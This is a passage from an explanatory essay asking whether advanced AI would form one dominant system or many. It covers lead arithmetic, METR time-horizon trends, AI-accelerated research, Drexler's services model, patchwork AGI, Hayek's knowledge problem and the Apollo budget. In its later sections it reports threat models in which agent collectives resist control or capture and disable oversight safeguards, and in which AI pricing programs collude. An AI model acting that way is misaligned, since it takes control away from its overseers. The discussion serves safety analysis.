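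In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent today to, say, 95 percent, and let it conquer the rest. But reaching 95 percent would take a much larger relative gain than Britain's. The ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose by a factor of about 17.5. The same increase would take a country from 15 percent to about 76 percent, while reaching 95 percent would require a factor of about 108.

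Economic output is also a poor guide to which countries can conquer others. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. A coalition with only 5 percent of world output might hold out in the same way. But a country that alone learned to block nuclear missiles might not need a large economic lead. Several countries might also accelerate at nearly the same time, and then none would gain a decisive advantage.

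### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader but *L* months later. If ability doubles every *d* months, the leader is always 2^(L/d) times as capable as the rival. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio is about 3.2.

The result is different if growth is hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before and ability approaches infinity at a finite date *T*. In the simplest case, the leader's ability at time *t* is proportional to 1/(T − t), and the rival's is proportional to 1/(T − t + L) because it is *L* months behind. The ratio of the leader's ability to the rival's is then 1 + L/(T − t).

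| Time left before *T* | Ratio if growth is exponential | Ratio if growth is hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 3.2 | 3 |
| 1 month | 3.2 | 7 |
| 1 week | 3.2 | about 27 |

Under exponential growth, a six-month lead that is too small for domination today will still be too small in ten years, unless the leader also grows faster than its rivals. Under hyperbolic growth, the ratio between the leader and its rivals keeps rising and eventually exceeds any limit, even if the lead stays at six months. The hyperbolic leader also looks less dominant at first than an exponential one would, so close competition now does not tell us much about how the race will end.

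The hyperbolic column corresponds to φ = 2 in the equation Sandberg discussed for the growth of knowledge. If φ is 1.5, each ratio is squared, so the lead is 2.25 a year before *T* and 49 a month before.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the outcome depends mainly on how far growth follows the curve before something flattens it. If dominance required a ratio of 108, a leader six months ahead would reach it less than two days before *T*, when the formula is least believable. If a ratio of 7 were enough, the curve would need to hold only until a month before *T*.

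A lead can widen or disappear even without hyperbolic growth if rivals grow at different speeds. If the leader doubles every 3.6 months and the rival every five, the ratio between them doubles about every 13 months. In the spring of 2026, Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic was the smaller of the two, so its faster growth was shrinking OpenAI's lead.

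### What the doubling time measures

The figure of 3.6 months comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which an AI is likely to succeed half the time, which it calls the AI's time horizon. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days since 2023. At those slower rates, a six-month lag would mean a time horizon shorter by a factor of about 1.9 or 2.6, compared with 3.2 at the November rate.

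Hyperbolic growth would produce shrinking doubling times, but so could one or two jumps to a faster exponential. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fitted the data from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, but those data predate the recent acceleration.

But a time horizon 3.2 times as long as a rival's does not give a system 3.2 times the money, chips, weapons or influence. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work, which depends on context and other people.

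Even within software, a tenfold increase in task length does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Estimates of how quickly time horizons double are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

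In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam, the novelist who had argued that diminishing returns would prevent an explosion, compared estimates based on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI in their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. This is strong evidence against reading the benchmark as a measure of real work. It does not show how far ahead any one company is, and Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two.

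Outsiders cannot easily check whether one company is far ahead, because companies keep their best models to themselves for a time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies devote something like 10,000 times as much computing power to their own use of AI as the public uses. A ranking of public models could therefore miss a large private lead, or suggest a lead that does not exist if a rival is holding back an equally good model.

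### AI that speeds up AI research

In Yudkowsky's account, a lead grows because the leader's AI helps make the next AI. By late 2026 there was direct evidence that this was happening. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and the figure fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

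Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI assistance alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

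Doubling the pace once would halve the doubling time, but growth would remain exponential rather than become hyperbolic. A six-month lead would then be worth a constant factor of about 10 instead of 3.2. For the lead to keep growing, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research further, and the leader would have to keep most of the benefit.

OpenAI's account of its own research is more mixed. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Two months later, OpenAI's agents could finish 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models, according to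 Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

Judgment seems to be the weak point elsewhere too. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Ten thousand agents in one company

In September 2026, OpenAI showed what one company can do with many compatible copies of an AI. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an answer to a question that had been open for about 90 years, whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). A single agent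 would need about a century of continuous work to match those hours. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it called "significantly more capable" than its new public one and put the computing cost in the millions of dollars, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026).

The agents on the Navier–Stokes team needed no converter to translate their concepts for one another, because they all ran on one company's system. Yudkowsky has argued that human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas a developer could plausibly run more and more of an AI. The team fits that description well. If knowledge is hard to trade between companies but moves almost freely within them, a company with more chips can use them to run a larger team that works as one, while several smaller companies with the same total number of chips cannot.

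There are two reasons not to read too much into the example. A proof is a good task for a crowd of agents because a computer can check every step, but 10,000 copies might be much less useful for choosing a research direction. The competition was also close. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been working on the same problem. They alleged that OpenAI's work might have drawn on drafts they had entered into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied having seen their work.

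### Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and leaks

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the evidence for explosive growth in machine intelligence is too weak to justify belief in it. Harris (2024) sets out Thorstad's reasons in *Summary*. One is that good ideas become harder to find. By one estimate, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry maintained its pace only by spending far more. Another is that better hardware improves machine intelligence less than one might expect. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but exponential gains in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

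Thorstad also criticized Bostrom's argument that roughly constant design effort had doubled computer capacity every 18 months, so smarter designers should produce ever faster doublings. The effort had actually risen enormously, so the history does not support that conclusion.

If Thorstad is right that growth will slow, leads will shrink too. Suppose ability starts at zero and rises by the same amount each month. A rival six months behind would have half the leader's ability after one year, but 90 percent of it after five. A project would therefore have to win early.

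Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, replied that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most useful work and that the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had offered diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt, not as a decisive one. He also warned against confusing a jump to a higher growth rate with growth that keeps accelerating. Sevilla's reply makes a fast singularity more plausible but does little to support the case for a *local* takeoff, because in the models he had in mind, the whole economy supplies the output and speeds up.

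Physical bottlenecks are a more serious problem for a project trying to break away alone. A leading AI company needs chips, electricity and factories that belong to others. Hanson's list implies that these suppliers would share in its gains, and they could also sell to its rivals. A software explosion would reduce this dependence by getting more out of the chips the company already has, but research has bottlenecks too. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, considered what happens if faster coding does not speed up the rest of the work. If researchers spend half their time on that other work, and each piece of code requires a proportional amount of it, even instant coding could at most double their output.

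One reply in the discussion of Thorstad's paper was that bottlenecks are not independent, since a company short of data can look for methods that need less of it or use computing power to produce more. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

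Those redactions also bear on the old argument about trading knowledge. Anthropic told METR that their purpose was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would have little reason to hide its methods if they were useless to differently designed systems. So Hanson seems to have been right that leaked ideas help rivals. Yudkowsky may still be right that growth stays local, but because of secrecy rather than the incompatibility he had proposed.

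Rivals can also steal secrets. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Yudkowsky's barrier would not prevent this, because someone who copies a whole system has nothing to translate. Two rival powers would then have the same model, and neither would have a decisive advantage.

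## The case for a singularity made of many systems

Even if no project pulls decisively ahead, machines could drive change faster than people can follow. Several writers expect a singularity of this kind, in which many systems trade, specialize and check one another without merging into one system. They disagree about whether those systems would be products on a market, members of a research team, or whole societies of people and machines.

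### Services instead of a superintelligent agent

The most detailed version comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) started from the fact that AI companies already develop systems to perform tasks for customers, such as translating a document or planning a car's route. He called these tasks services. A translation service takes in one text, returns another and stops. It might need superhuman knowledge of chemistry and history to translate well, but it would not need plans of its own or the ability to redesign itself.

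Drexler's argument for rapid growth is that advances in AI let developers automate more human tasks, including those that make up AI research. This will speed up the research and bring further advances. Good had imagined this loop inside a machine that designs its own successor, while Drexler described it happening across an industry, where one tool searches for better network designs, another tunes the training, and others test the results.

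The most important service is the one that develops new services. If a customer needs something that no existing system can do, this service builds a system that can. Together, the systems could then do anything a general agent could do, although no single system could do everything. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, from a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) says that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

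Sterling asked who would pay for a singularity. In Drexler's account, customers pay for one service at a time, and nobody has much reason to pay for a self-transforming agent. Anyone able to build such an agent could more easily build the services, which are also easier to test.

Drexler expected developers to get broad ability by combining narrow systems, but large language models were broad from the start. The same model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. Companies do sell these models by the task, much as he described. But if thousands of services run on one model, the world is already unified in one of the senses set out earlier, even if the services have different names and owners.

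### General ability through trade

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later described how general ability might arise without anyone building a general system. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that AGI will first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself.

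Their example is a financial report that none of four agents could have produced alone. The first agent takes the request and divides the work among the others. The second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and the fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then assembles the report.

They also give an economic reason to expect such networks. The best general model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best model becomes cheap, a specialized one may still be slightly cheaper. AGI would then be "a state of affairs", a mature economy of agents rather than a particular machine.

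Whether this happens depends on the cost of dealing with other agents. Suppose a general agent can write the report for $10 and four specialists can do it for $4. Hiring the specialists saves money only if finding them, briefing them and checking their work costs less than $6. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse if such costs stay high, and to grow very quickly if shared protocols bring them close to zero. Incompatible technologies would hold back a divided singularity too, because they make trade between specialists more expensive and give customers a reason to buy everything from one general system.

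The network might become general gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better way of assigning tasks. Perhaps nobody would notice at first, because there would be no single system to test. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper from the same line of work, describes the default path as an unplanned agent economy that is open to the human economy.

The argument from ability has since weakened. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not handle software tasks longer than three hours, but Kinniment and colleagues found public models reaching up to 27 hours in November 2026. A single agent can now search, read filings and run code, so the financial report no longer needs four agents. The argument from price still holds as long as using specialists saves more than it costs to hire them.

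### Do diverse groups discover more?

Singer and Garzino Demo, two philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a different reason to expect many systems. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), they argued that deep discoveries will come from diverse groups of AI agents rather than from a single superintelligent one.

They think diverse groups search more widely, because a method that gets stuck in one place may succeed in another. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images showed constraints on the structure of DNA, and Watson and Crick, using different theoretical tools, worked out the double helix from them. Diverse groups are also slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades most doctors blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept the bacterial hypothesis alive until others could show it was right.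 A diverse group can also have some members follow the evidence closely while others try long shots, as the Wright brothers did.

Diversity causes friction and slows communication in human groups. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI groups to avoid most of these drawbacks, since differences in training don't cause resentment and agents can explore alternatives in parallel.

They don't count the "experts" inside a single model as a group. Many leading models already route each piece of text to a few of these experts, but developers train them together toward one objective, so they tend to share blind spots. Asking a model to criticize its own answer has a similar weakness, because a critic with the same gap in its training data will probably miss the same mistake. They recommend varying the randomness of the agents' answers, the perspectives they take and, for the deepest differences, their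 training data and design. The agents could work in small teams, in hierarchies like a laboratory's, or in loose ecosystems where separate groups check each other's results.

### The theorem behind the claim

For mathematical support they rely on Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The theorem concerns solvers who look for the best of a finite set of solutions. Each solver starts somewhere, moves to a solution at least as good, and stops. It has these conditions:

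- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve on it.
- One solver has the highest average score.
- A group gets stuck only where all its members are stuck.

Under these conditions, randomly picked solvers do better at some group sizes than the same number of top scorers from a larger pool.

An example with two methods shows why. Suppose four engine designs score 30, 50, 80 and 100. Method P can turn the 30 or the 80 into the 100 but can't improve the 50. Method Q can turn the 50 into the 80 but can't improve the 30 or the 80. Across the four starting points, the final score averages 87.5 with P and 72.5 with Q. Together they always reach 100, because Q can turn the 50 into the 80, which P can then turn into the 100.

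If a coin toss decides which method each of ten solvers uses, the chance that the group includes both methods is about 99.8 percent. If you choose a thousand solvers this way and keep the ten best, they will almost certainly all be copies of P and get stuck at 50, so the ten random solvers do better.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation. They gave random values between 0 and 100 to 2,000 points on a circle. Each solver had three step lengths and kept moving as long as one of its steps led to a higher value. The groups' average results were:

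| Group size and longest step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, up to 12 points | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, up to 12 points | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, up to 20 points | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups won each time, though by less when the groups were larger. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value. With that condition, it adds little to its assumptions that all the solvers together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails. The proof also depends on having many exact copies of each solver, which makes it useless for hiring people. When Thompson reran the simulation,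 groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that randomness rather than diversity was helping.

Later critics agreed that the result supports only limited conclusions. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) offers an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", based on different assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show when.

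The objection about copies is weaker for AI than for people, because developers can copy a model as often as they like. But the theorem requires that ten copies of a solver do no better than one, and copies of a language model don't behave that way. They can give different answers to the same question, because they choose words partly at random, and a coordinator can give each copy a different part of the work. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem all worked for one company on one system.

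The theorem also assumes that no single solver can always succeed, which is close to what the two sides disagree about. Thompson pointed out that in the simulation, a solver that checked all 2,000 points would match or beat any group. People who expect a single system to outgrow the rest think it will have that kind of advantage on real problems.

So Singer and Garzino Demo's historical cases support their argument better than the theorem does. The ulcer case is a good reason to keep several lines of research going, but not a reason for them to have different owners. One company could train ten very different models and run them as a team, and its competitors could still fall behind.

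### Superintelligence as a society

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a November 2025 talk, he said that corporations, democracies and religions already have abilities that individuals lack, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. One of his examples was Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories. No line worker can learn everything about making a car, but workers who received well-chosen information about the wider process found better ways to do their own part.

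Naam had made a similar comparison with corporations, but used it to argue that such superhuman minds improve without causing an intelligence explosion. Weyl's examples show that many minds can form something more capable than any of them. But these examples don't meet the usual definition of superintelligence, because a corporation staffed by people relies on those people for its intellectual work. A machine that far exceeded all of them would be new, so the history of corporations is a weak guide to whether there would be one such machine or many.

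In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) base a forecast on this view of intelligence. They call the idea of a single mind that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new forms of social organization rather than better brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's career. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, so that intelligence grows "like a city".

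Human cooperation is a suggestive precedent, but it was the only way people could become more capable, because they could not enlarge their brains, copy themselves or transfer memories. Machines can improve in all of these ways as well as by cooperating.

Evans and colleagues also cite evidence from inside single models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas wrote with three others, found that models trained to reason step by step produce something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct each other. Developers had not trained them to do this. Conversational behavior increased even when training rewarded only correct answers, and models first trained on examples of conversation learned to reason faster than those first trained on monologues.

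This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it weakens the conclusion that the future must consist of many systems. If the debate can take place inside one model, one system can have some of the benefits of a society. Singer and Garzino Demo would answer that the voices in such a debate share gaps. That answer applies to one model's internal debate, but not to a single company that runs several models.

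### When many systems count as one

The four agents that wrote the financial report could be either many systems or one, depending on who controls them. If a different company owns each agent, they form a market in which the first can hire the others for this job and they can all be working for its competitors an hour later. If one company owns all four, gives them a shared memory, and lets the first agent decide what the others work on and when to replace them, they are parts of one system. They may still go through the same steps and produce the same report as the separately owned agents.

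A practical way to tell the market from the company is to see what happens when their agents disagree. In the market, the agent that reads filings can refuse the job, charge more or sell to someone else, whereas in the company the first agent overrules it.

Tomašev and colleagues allow that some agents might form groups that act as a unit, as people do in corporations, while others are coordinated only by prices. They suggest watching for "intelligence cores", clusters of agents with stable connections that carry a lot of information. Drexler argued that a system of competing services is not equivalent to a single agent, even if every service acts rationally, because the services need not share a goal. For example, two rival travel agencies may both serve their customers well without a common plan.

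Weyl's idea of common knowledge suggests another sign of unity: whether the members of a group know that they share a belief. Without that knowledge, they can all believe something and still fail to act on it. *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It's Social* (2025), from Columbia's Data Science Institute, describes his concern that floods of distracting and divisive social media posts can break down this shared awareness. AI agents with a common memory could have common knowledge almost automatically, which would make it easier for them to act as one than for a human crowd of the same size.

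Competing services could therefore run on copies of one model and form one fast-growing economy, but have no singleton and share only part of their knowledge with each other. Whether this lasts depends largely on whether dispersed or central control works better.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that control of an economy should be dispersed because no planning board could ever get the information it would need to direct the whole. He was answering economists who had argued that a board with enough information could do it. Much of that information, Hayek replied, concerns a particular time and place and is hard to put into words. For example, a local shopkeeper might know which truck is about to make a trip half empty. If Hayek's argument also holds for machines, no single system could run the economy well, however intelligent it was.

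Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that powerful AI removes much of the obstacle. They used a model from the economics of property rights, in which ownership matters because contracts can't cover everything. They illustrated it with a café chain that has a head office and two local managers. Each party first makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Then they divide the proceeds, and each party's share depends on what it could have earned without the others. A manager who owns her café can keep it open if negotiations with head office fail, so she can expect to keep more of what her effort earns and has reason to work harder.

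Coordination has the opposite effect. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more productive when head office directs both cafés together. Let α be the share of her effort's ordinary return that she could earn without head office. The model divides the proceeds using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join.

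There are six orders. In three of them the manager arrives before head office, so only what she can earn alone counts. In one she arrives just after head office but before the other manager. In the remaining two she arrives last, and ownership makes no difference. If head office owns both cafés, the orders that matter give her an incentive of λ/6. If she owns her own, they give her 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

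λ > 1 + 3α.

In this version of the model, head office always puts in more effort when it is the owner, so meeting the condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If a manager working alone could earn a fifth of the usual return, coordination would have to make her effort more than 60 percent more productive.

This calculation assumes that head office can use what she knows. If her knowledge stays in her head, the café is worth little without her, and the gains from central direction disappear. Local ownership is then better in the model, which is consistent with Hayek's view.

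AI changes this by turning local knowledge into data that head office can copy, using sales records, recordings and sensors. It also lets head office handle more at once. For a chain of N similar cafés, of which head office can coordinate only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a hundred cafés and α still at a fifth, coordination needs to make effort about six times as productive if the head office can handle 20 cafés, but only about 1.2 times as productive if it can handle all hundred.

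Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to give away samples. Single-store businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. Ordinary computers helped cause this decline, so it is indirect evidence about AI, and national chains had other advantages too.

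The model is a better argument for larger firms than for one system that runs everything. Coordination may be worth a lot among cafés in the same chain, but a café and a shipyard have little to coordinate. With λ close to 1, the condition fails for almost any manager who can earn something alone. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the model doesn't rule out merging the café and the shipyard, though it gives little reason to.

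The model also assumes that local managers can't form a partnership without head office. That is reasonable for a franchise, but much less so for AI agents that can find and hire each other directly, like those Tomašev and colleagues describe. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also allow that AI might give local owners knowledge that only head office used to have, though they expect coordination to favor the center when local decisions depend heavily on one another.

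Singer and Garzino Demo think even an economy run entirely by AI would keep some decisions local. Signals take time to travel, so a trading program needs to be near the exchange and a Mars rover has to steer itself. But they cite studies from 2025 in which groups of AI agents often failed to beat one strong agent and sometimes made its answers worse. Those results count against their case, although the failure of a badly organized group doesn't show that a better organized one would fail.

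### Merging, colluding and absorbing

Emerj, an AI market-research firm, asked 32 AI researchers with PhDs whether AI would unite or fragment after a singularity. Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* reports that about 58 percent expected fragmentation, 21 percent expected unity, and 21 percent said neither or both. These percentages fit 24 answers (14, 5 and 5) rather than 32, so some researchers probably skipped the question. The survey is undated, but its earliest forecast period starts in 2021, so it probably took place around 2020, before ChatGPT. It records opinions at the time, but with so few answers it is poor evidence about the future.

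The most common reason given for expecting many systems was that competition would keep AIs separate. James Hughes thought it unlikely that a Chinese government AI would merge with one from Google. Hanson, who had expected AI developers to converge on shared standards, said that coordination was too hard for AIs to manage quickly on a global scale. On the other side, Roman Yampolskiy expected the best algorithms and shared data to produce a unified superintelligence, and Eyal Amir expected winner-takes-all markets to leave only large companies. Tijn van der Zant thought AIs would keep both merging and splitting, with neither process dominating.

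Merging could appeal to the systems themselves. Two rivals may each do worse because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain, and Emerj notes that this problem disappears if they become one agent. But their owners would have to agree to it, and each would give up control of a valuable system. Drexler argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, since such decisions are rarely urgent and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. If he is right, a merger of AI systems would still have to go through lawyers and governments, as company mergers do now.

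AI systems could collude without merging or getting anyone's permission. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, by reacting to the market. Drexler considered collusion among AI systems fragile and easy to disrupt. It is hard to sustain among systems that have different knowledge, compete to expose each other's mistakes and keep no memory of past dealings. But agents in a real market may be copies of the same model, and they may trade with each other thousands of times a day. If they learned to act together across the whole economy, it would matter little that they were nominally separate systems.

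The absorption described in the previous section could start with a group instead of a single machine. Tomašev and colleagues warn that one collective of agents might quickly outcompete the rest of the market and use its gains to resist control. A company that assigns tasks to everyone else's agents would be well placed to do this, because it would see which ones performed best and could replace or buy them. The researchers propose limits on how much computing power and influence any agent, owner or group can gather.

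Such limits need an enforcer. Tomašev and colleagues want a central register that ties every agent to a legal owner, along with automatic brakes that could pause all nonessential market activity in an emergency. An authority with that power over the world's agents would resemble a singleton in some ways, even if it used the power only to keep competitors apart. The researchers warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture the authority and switch off its safeguards or turn them into weapons.

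## Whether anyone would pay for it: the space program and AI spending

An authority over the world's AI agents would need funding, as would any other attempt to turn separate systems into one. People who doubt that anyone would pay often cite the space program. Its history supports part of their argument, but the program continued after the last Moon landing.

### How the United States bought a Moon landing

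In April 1961, President Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviet Union to the Moon. He wanted a space program that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". NASA could answer quickly because it had been considering a crewed landing since 1959. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, Project Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Apollo and its supporting projects made up three-fifths of US space program spending in those years.

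NASA's whole budget rose and fell with Apollo:

| Fiscal year | Share of federal spending | Budget in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.76% | $15 billion |
| 1964 | 3.52% | $70 billion |
| 1966 | 4.41% | $65 billion |
| 1969 | 2.31% | $43 billion |
| 1972 | 1.48% | $30 billion |
| 1975 | 0.98% | $23 billion |
| 1986 | 0.75% | $24 billion |
| 2013 | 0.49% | $24 billion |
| 2026 | 0.33% | $24 billion |

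NASA's budget lost two-thirds of its value between 1964 and 1975. It has stayed far below its peak since then, but it hasn't collapsed. NASA's share of the federal budget kept shrinking after 1975, mainly because the rest of the budget grew.

Some of the early decline in spending was normal. Such projects cost most while engineers are still designing and testing, so Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. But NASA was also giving up the means to continue. It had ordered 15 Saturn V rockets, with the option of a second batch. On August 1, 1968, before any crew had flown on one, NASA administrator James Webb in effect closed the production line by refusing to pay for parts for a sixteenth, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*.

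In January 1970, after two successful landings, Webb's successor, Thomas Paine, canceled Apollo 20 so that its rocket could launch the Skylab space station. The next month he presented Congress with a budget more than $500 million below the previous year's. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a copy of a NASA history, lists what he gave up to meet it, including a rocket test site in Mississippi and a new electronics research center in Massachusetts. NASA canceled two more landings that September. President Nixon proposed dropping Apollo 16 and 17 as well, but an official in his budget office talked him out of it. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972. Two complete Saturn V rockets never flew, and their stages are now on display.

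In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA wrote that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and that the program needed no further funding. The government had wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and it had done so. More landings would have brought back more rocks and knowledge, but they would not have served that goal.

People argued even then about whether the space program paid for itself. The physicist Ralph Lapp said in 1968 that if it did, NASA should be able to survive as a private company. Three years later, a study for NASA by the Midwest Research Institute estimated a 33 percent rate of return on civilian space research. Even if that estimate was right, a private NASA might have gone bankrupt, because the benefits went to firms and consumers across the economy and NASA had no way to charge them.

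### The long stall and the restart

The writer Piero Scaruffi (2018) used spaceflight to argue against the singularity in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a book on AI. He noted that Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon barely eight years after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and that nobody had returned since 1972. He thought most technologies grow quickly for a while and then slow down. As an example of fast growth, the number of radio stations in the United States rose from five in 1921 to 525 in 1923. In his view, believers in the singularity treat machine intelligence as the one exception to this pattern. He also recalled Heinz von Foerster's 1960 prediction that population growth would become infinite by Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that has now passed without any such event.

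Scaruffi's examples slowed down for different reasons, though. The telephone, which 40 percent of American households had by 1917, could not keep spreading at the same rate once most people owned one. Moon landings stopped after six because their only customer stopped paying for them. Only the Moon landings are evidence about missing incentives, because a technology that saturates its market stays in wide use, while one that loses its only customer can fall out of use.

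Scaruffi also liked to ask what machines could do that they could not do five years earlier, and said people named only small refinements or things that weren't true. An easy answer now is the Navier–Stokes problem, which no machine could have settled five years ago.

In his 2007 talk on how a singularity might fail to happen, Vinge said that the pioneering in space had been real until about 1980, and that some satellites were useful enough to make money even when reaching low orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram. But it still cost that much in 2007, and he called talk of sending people into space at such prices a "doubly gold-plated sham". The price kept payloads small, so engineers had to make everything on board unusually compact and reliable, which made the equipment expensive too.

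Vinge wanted the public to reject any major program of human spaceflight that did not first aim to make launches at least ten times cheaper. He suggested, among other things, that governments or large companies promise a certain tonnage of business every year to whoever reached a set price. NASA did something similar in December 2008, when it ordered 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station from SpaceX, then a small company, for $1.6 billion. The contract didn't set a price per kilogram, but it gave a new supplier a customer it could count on. SpaceX later learned to land its boosters and fly them again.

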